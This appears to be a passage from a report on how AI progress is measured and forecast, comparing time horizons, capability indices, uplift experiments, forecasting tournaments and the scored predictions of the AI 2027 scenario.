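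- **Effects in use**, based on what people actually do with AI. This is the most relevant to policy, but the data arrive only after the effects have begun.

Measurement error also distorts the lowest and highest scores most. Suppose a model is equally good in ten fields, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one level. On average, the highest score will be 1.5 levels too high and the lowest 1.5 too low, so the model will appear to have a gap of about three levels between its best and worst fields. With 20 fields, the false gap grows to 3.7 levels. Anyone tracking the lowest and highest scores should therefore keep the list of fields fixed and retest the extreme ones before drawing conclusions.

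### Counting the work AI does

The measures so far test AI on tasks that researchers chose, but companies can also count how much of their real work AI completes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The share is 79% for checking on training runs but only 25% for complex programming on the software that runs finished models, so the average is a poor guide to either.

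A share of tasks doesn't translate directly into faster research. If AI takes over part of a person's working time and the rest proceeds as before, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of working time taken over)

If AI takes over 46% of the time a job requires, the speed-up is 1.9x, and at 79% it is 4.8x. Both are upper limits, because people also need time to explain the task and check the answer. The calculation requires shares of time rather than of tasks, and the tasks AI completes may well be the shorter ones. The share of tasks completed will also look high if employees mostly give agents jobs they expect the agents to finish, and it may fall when better agents lead people to hand over harder work.

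OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) divides the company's internal measures into inputs (such as how much staff use agents), the research process, and outputs (such as experiments and lines of code changed). Inputs are the easiest to count and the least informative. Some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, which shows that the company values them but not that they are worth the cost. Lines of code are classed as an output but are a poor measure of progress, because a good programmer can improve a program by deleting half of it. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

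### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the measure closest to what forecasters of AI research want to know. The most reliable way to measure it is to randomly allow or forbid AI use on each task in an experiment. METR did this in 2025 with experienced software developers, who took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up in which developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered the results unreliable because some developers declined to take part, no longer wanting to work without AI, and others did not submit the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

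This selection effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the others. The true uplift is 10 ÷ 7.5, or 1.33x. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured uplift falls to 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17x, and if they withhold all five, it falls to 1x. The bias grows as AI becomes more useful, so the experiment could show little progress when progress is fastest.

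METR has since tried a design without this problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI to work on the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

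Nobody could withhold tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the experiment measures the gain from one model to the next, not the total uplift. Fable 5's total uplift would be 3.6x if Opus 4.6 already doubled the speed of this work, but only 1.8x if Opus 4.6 gave no help. The experiment also covers a single task with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work where AI does best. A series of such experiments on different tasks could show how fast uplift is growing, but not how large it was at the start.

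### Drawing a line on a continuous scale

The measures answer different questions, so a forecaster should choose one according to the event in question.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can forecast | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | overlapping benchmark scores, and new hard tests | scores on other tests, the general pace of progress | hides differences between fields and says little about real work |
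| Time horizon | human times for many tasks, including long ones | the length of checkable tasks that AI can do | the level depends on the tasks, and long horizons are very uncertain |
| Demand scales | detailed ratings of tasks and many results | success on a particular new task | errors in the ratings, and too few levels for the best models |
| Floor and peaks | a fixed list of separately measured abilities | which dangers or jobs to watch | measurement error exaggerates the extremes, and the list may omit an ability |
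| Share of work done | company records | how much of a kind of work AI will take over | people choose which tasks to hand over |
| Uplift | randomised experiments | how much AI will speed up research | people avoid working without AI, and one task may not represent the rest |

Setting a threshold on these measures turns them back into stages. Kokotajlo and colleagues did this when they tied the Automated Coder to an 80% time horizon. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is twice the earlier pace of progress, and an AGI level requires the capability floor to pass a threshold. On the ECI, one could call every model above 150 points "GPT-5 class".

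Thresholds are necessary when someone has to decide whether to act, but they discard information. If a safety rule applied from a horizon of eight hours, it would cover Opus 4.6 based on the model's central estimate, although the confidence interval extends down to 5.3 hours. The rule would also treat a model with a nine-hour horizon the same as one with a 60-hour horizon. Recording each model's measured horizon as well as its stage avoids some of this loss. If the threshold turns out to be in the wrong place, people can then move it and reclassify older models, which they couldn't do from the stages alone.

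A single threshold also hides how uneven a system's abilities are. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures OpenAI published two months later don't contradict the announcement, since they count only work done without human help. But someone who had heard only that AI was now a research intern would be unlikely to guess that it could handle most checks on training runs without help and still fail at three-quarters of the complex programming tasks.

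## Which representations have forecast better so far

Forecasters can describe the same future AI system as a stage, such as "research intern", a score on an index, a time horizon, or a profile of separate abilities, such as a table of completion rates. The evidence on which description leads to the most accurate forecasts is indirect, because existing forecasts also differ in many other ways.

### What a fair test needs

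No study seems to have tested forecasters while varying only the representation they use. A fair test would randomly assign them to describe AI's future either in stages or with an index or a profile, and give them all the same information on the same date. They would then all give probabilities for the same events, such as an AI system reaching a certain benchmark score by a certain date.

The researchers would also need a scoring rule, such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster who thinks in stages gives a 20% chance that AI will pass a benchmark within a year, and one who extends the trend in scores gives 70%. If AI passes, the first forecaster scores 0.64 and the second scores 0.09. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.49.

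| Forecast | Brier score if AI passes | Brier score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The Brier score is "proper", which means forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%.

Even a whole contest may not show which forecaster is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answered the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but scores varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

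The answers to questions about AI also depend on each other. If AI progress speeds up in general, someone who expected the old speed will be wrong about twenty benchmarks at once, which is closer to one mistake than to twenty. Results also arrive slowly. Of the 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, only 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

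### Scores and levels in the same survey

One survey comes fairly close to a direct comparison, because its participants forecast both benchmark scores and stage-like levels. In Epoch AI's report on its 421 forecasters' predictions for 2025, the median benchmark forecasts were mostly good, as with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, which then ran from low to critical.

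| Risk area | Change in level | Median probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But with only three questions, a single outcome can change the score a lot. If OpenAI had left the weapons level at medium, the score would have been a respectable 0.12.

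The levels created difficulties that benchmark scores don't. A model could reach the high level for weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to people with basic training. Many forecasters argued that new threats were too hard for AI. They seem to have been right about that, but they underestimated how much AI could help people with basic training. The persuasion question had no answer because OpenAI changed its list of levels.

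The survey also asked when machines would outperform people at every task. Participants who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. A forecaster's date for a distant stage was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy over the next year. For the same reason, a good record over one year is weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right.

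### Superforecasters and experts

Many of the largest misses were on questions about exact scores and events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines forecasts from 2022 by 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved.

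| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate, energy and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the formula either. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

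The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer monthly surveys. For many quantities, they give a median and a range, with a 25% chance that the result falls below the range and a 25% chance that it falls above. Their calibration can be checked because about half of all results should fall within the range.

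The panel's first forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low. The median expert expected a top score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected at least 90%. AI had passed both levels by September 2026.

The panel's forecasts for hard programming problems failed even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. This miss looks somewhat less dramatic given how small the test was. A reader noted in a comment on the report that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three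 different ones.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April.

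The typical expert's forecast matched a growth trend that had ended about two years earlier. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings. Over the 8.4 months from the survey's opening to the end of the year, that is one doubling every seven months, which is how fast the horizon had grown until 2024. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours.

The panel is also asked some stage-like questions. Participants predict whether their fellow panellists will choose the slow, moderate or rapid progress scenario as the best description of 2030. They also predict when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Since the same people forecast benchmark scores, the results may eventually show whether they predict stages less accurately than scores. But a panellist could get the stage questions wrong by misjudging other panellists' opinions rather than AI progress.

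### Todd's scorecard

Todd compared a broader set of forecasts with the results up to October 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
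| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion; Todd: $225 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on jobs and GDP | most people, including Todd: not large | not large |

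Todd made five formal forecasts with ranges. Three results fell within his ranges or seemed on course to do so. The other two forecasts, both about benchmarks, predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Company leaders often talk about AI in stages and did well in this comparison, but it can't show whether stage thinking helped them, because they had also seen unreleased models and internal research plans that outsiders had not. They also made their predictions informally, mostly without probabilities, and Todd judged them with hindsight.

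### How AI 2027 scored

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions from its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At roughly that pace, a level of AI that the scenario reaches after ten months would actually take 15.

| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
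| $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company | about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the original graph contained an error. Reality was slightly ahead of a typical simulation from the group's model but well behind the curve the group had published. The overall grade also depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These choices are all defensible, but the group was grading its own predictions.

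By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to 70–90%. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The story's qualitative predictions are harder to grade. FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast and expected the superhuman coder later than the main authors did, reviewed them in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The writer concedes that nobody can measure how many details of a story were right, but finds the parallels unnerving. In the scenario, an AI trained to program becomes a good hacker as a side effect, and the company keeps a later model from the public. Both happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026, although the scenario had the company withholding a model only in January 2027. But China's large role in the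 story had no obvious counterpart. FutureSearch moved its own date for the superhuman coder by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

Todd ranks *AI 2027*, a scenario built from stages, among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It did better than many superforecasters who had answered precise questions about benchmarks, so avoiding stages was not enough to make a forecast accurate. This counts against any simple claim that stages cause forecasting errors.

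Yet most of the predictions that can be checked so far don't depend on the scenario's stages. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mainly extended trends in computing power, revenue and time horizons. The superhuman coder doesn't arrive until March 2027, and the claim that it leads to superintelligence within months is still untested. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is the closest thing to an early test, and in November that estimate was ahead of the scenario.

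AI also beat most expectations over this period, which tends to make the boldest forecast look best whether or not its method was good. *AI 2027* was too optimistic where progress was slower, as on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. It is also a single scenario, and its fame partly reflects how well it has held up. A fairer sample would include forgotten scenarios from the same year.

### Extending a trend into new data

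Trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but its accuracy depends on the period used to fit the trend. METR's time horizon, published in March 2025 with a doubling time of about seven months, provides a clear test. A month later, one of the curves behind *AI 2027* started with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025.

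| Model | Released | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | METR's estimate and interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 6.3 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

All three models had longer horizons than either trend forecast. The slower trend's forecasts fall below all three models' intervals, while the faster trend's fall inside them. This isn't quite conclusive, because the starting point is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was really 1.8 hours, the top of its interval, the slower trend also passes through all three intervals.

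Both forecasts use the same representation, yet after a year they differ by almost a factor of two. The choice of period therefore mattered a great deal, and a good fit to past data couldn't settle it. METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) objects that METR ruled out only a few other curves quantitatively. The objection was fair, since growth soon departed from METR's line, though it was faster than the line predicted, not slower.

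The Epoch Capabilities Index had the same problem. Extending its old trend from April 2024 to December 2025 would have predicted a gain of 14 points, but the fitted gain was 26. The newer, faster trend has since held up better. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that it was continuing in July.

### One number or several?

Some studies compare different representations on the same data, although none includes stages. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways to predict the best scores on six benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and checked it on newer ones, using 38 models in all. Some methods predicted the scores directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the general capability factor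 or an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then used it to predict the scores.

| Intermediate step | Typical error, starting from release date | Typical error, starting from training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| general capability factor | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Using the general factor as an intermediate step reduced the error from either starting point. Release date probably works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. The test periods were short, though, some only two months, and few models were at the frontier.

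Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026, using Elo ratings because these were available for nearly all leading models. Their benchmarks overlap with those in Epoch AI's survey, so the formula's forecasts can be compared with those of the human forecasters. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Formula | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
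| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the survey had similar errors on the first two benchmarks, but the survey was much more accurate on RE-Bench. The researchers had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models, which survey respondents could take into account. The formula's RE-Bench forecast also relied on results from METR, which hadn't tried hard to get each model's best performance. That forecast was too low, but its range for when AI would match the experts was very wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

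*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to comparing a single index with a profile. Zhu used the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11.

| Predictor | Variation explained on the economic benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
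| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors calculated from the other benchmarks | 81% |

Three factors therefore predicted slightly better than one. Zhu's confidence interval for the improvement excludes zero, and the improvement remained when he kept only one version of each model. But one factor did better than three when he used methods based on decision trees, which made worse predictions overall. A standard statistical test also supported keeping only one factor. The extra factors carried useful information even though the economic benchmarks didn't clearly measure a separate ability.

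How the single number is calculated matters much more than whether two others are added. The first of Zhu's three factors alone explained only 11% of the variation, probably because his method spreads general ability across all three. The plain average explained seven times as much.

Zhu tested predictions of missing scores in a single snapshot from July 2026, not of future scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* comes closer to forecasting by fitting a model to the lowest 80% of scores on a benchmark and predicting the highest 20%. Repeating Zhu's comparison with that split would show whether a profile also helps predict the scores of AI models stronger than any used to fit it. For now, a single index seems good enough for typical benchmarks, and a profile may improve on it a little. A profile could help more with unusual abilities, but none of these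 benchmarks tests an ability that most developers ignore.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

Stage thinking can explain only some of these errors. The experts who expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours were forecasting a continuous quantity, and their answer matches an outdated growth rate. Todd's early forecasts erred similarly, often falling halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Hedging this way was reasonable while nobody knew which trend would last, but the faster one continued.

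Caution about fast growth also explains the worst miss in Epoch AI's survey. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion.

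Misreading the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores is a separate mistake that contributed to Todd's low forecast for FrontierMath. It can't explain the revenue miss, because revenue has no maximum. Forecasters who know about the curve can still be wrong. Some survey participants expected SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% because scores had reached the steep part of the curve, but the actual score was 80.9%.

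Some of the questions were flawed. Many people gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny, so they were predicting company behaviour as well as AI's ability. The hard programming test had only 15 problems, so a single extra solution moved the score by almost seven points.

The clearest example of an error from stage thinking is still mathematics, where Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. The weapons question may be another, because forecasters who focused on the invention of new threats overlooked an easier way to reach the same level. Both errors were about which abilities belong together. The errors about revenue and time horizons were about speed, and a forecaster who used an index instead of stages could still make them.

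### What trends failed to predict

Benchmark trends have been a poor guide to AI's effects on the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, even though many underestimated benchmark scores. AI revenue grew faster than even the optimists in Epoch AI's survey expected. Public concern rose less than respondents expected, with about 0.6% of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, compared with a median forecast of 2%.

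Smooth trends also failed to show when AI agents would become useful to programmers. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said they were transforming his profession. Wiblin finds no breakthrough that would explain the change. He thinks the chance of error at each step fell far enough that handing over a well-specified task became faster than doing it oneself. If so, steady progress crossed a real threshold for users. Stage thinking is useful for describing that kind of change, but no stage model had predicted when it would happen.

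Extrapolating a trend without any limit can produce badly wrong forecasts. For example, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 8,400% over five and a half months in 2026. Wiblin calculates that at this pace it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. Growth has to slow before then, but the revenue figures alone can't show when.

Evidence is thinnest for messy work, where goals are vague and nobody can check the result automatically. Researchers have let AI agents manage a real café and a real shop, including their staff, suppliers and paperwork, and Wiblin reports that the agents still struggled. He considers the difference between such work and clean benchmark tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. These experiments are too few and too different to form a trend, so forecasters have little to extrapolate from for the abilities that many jobs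 depend on.
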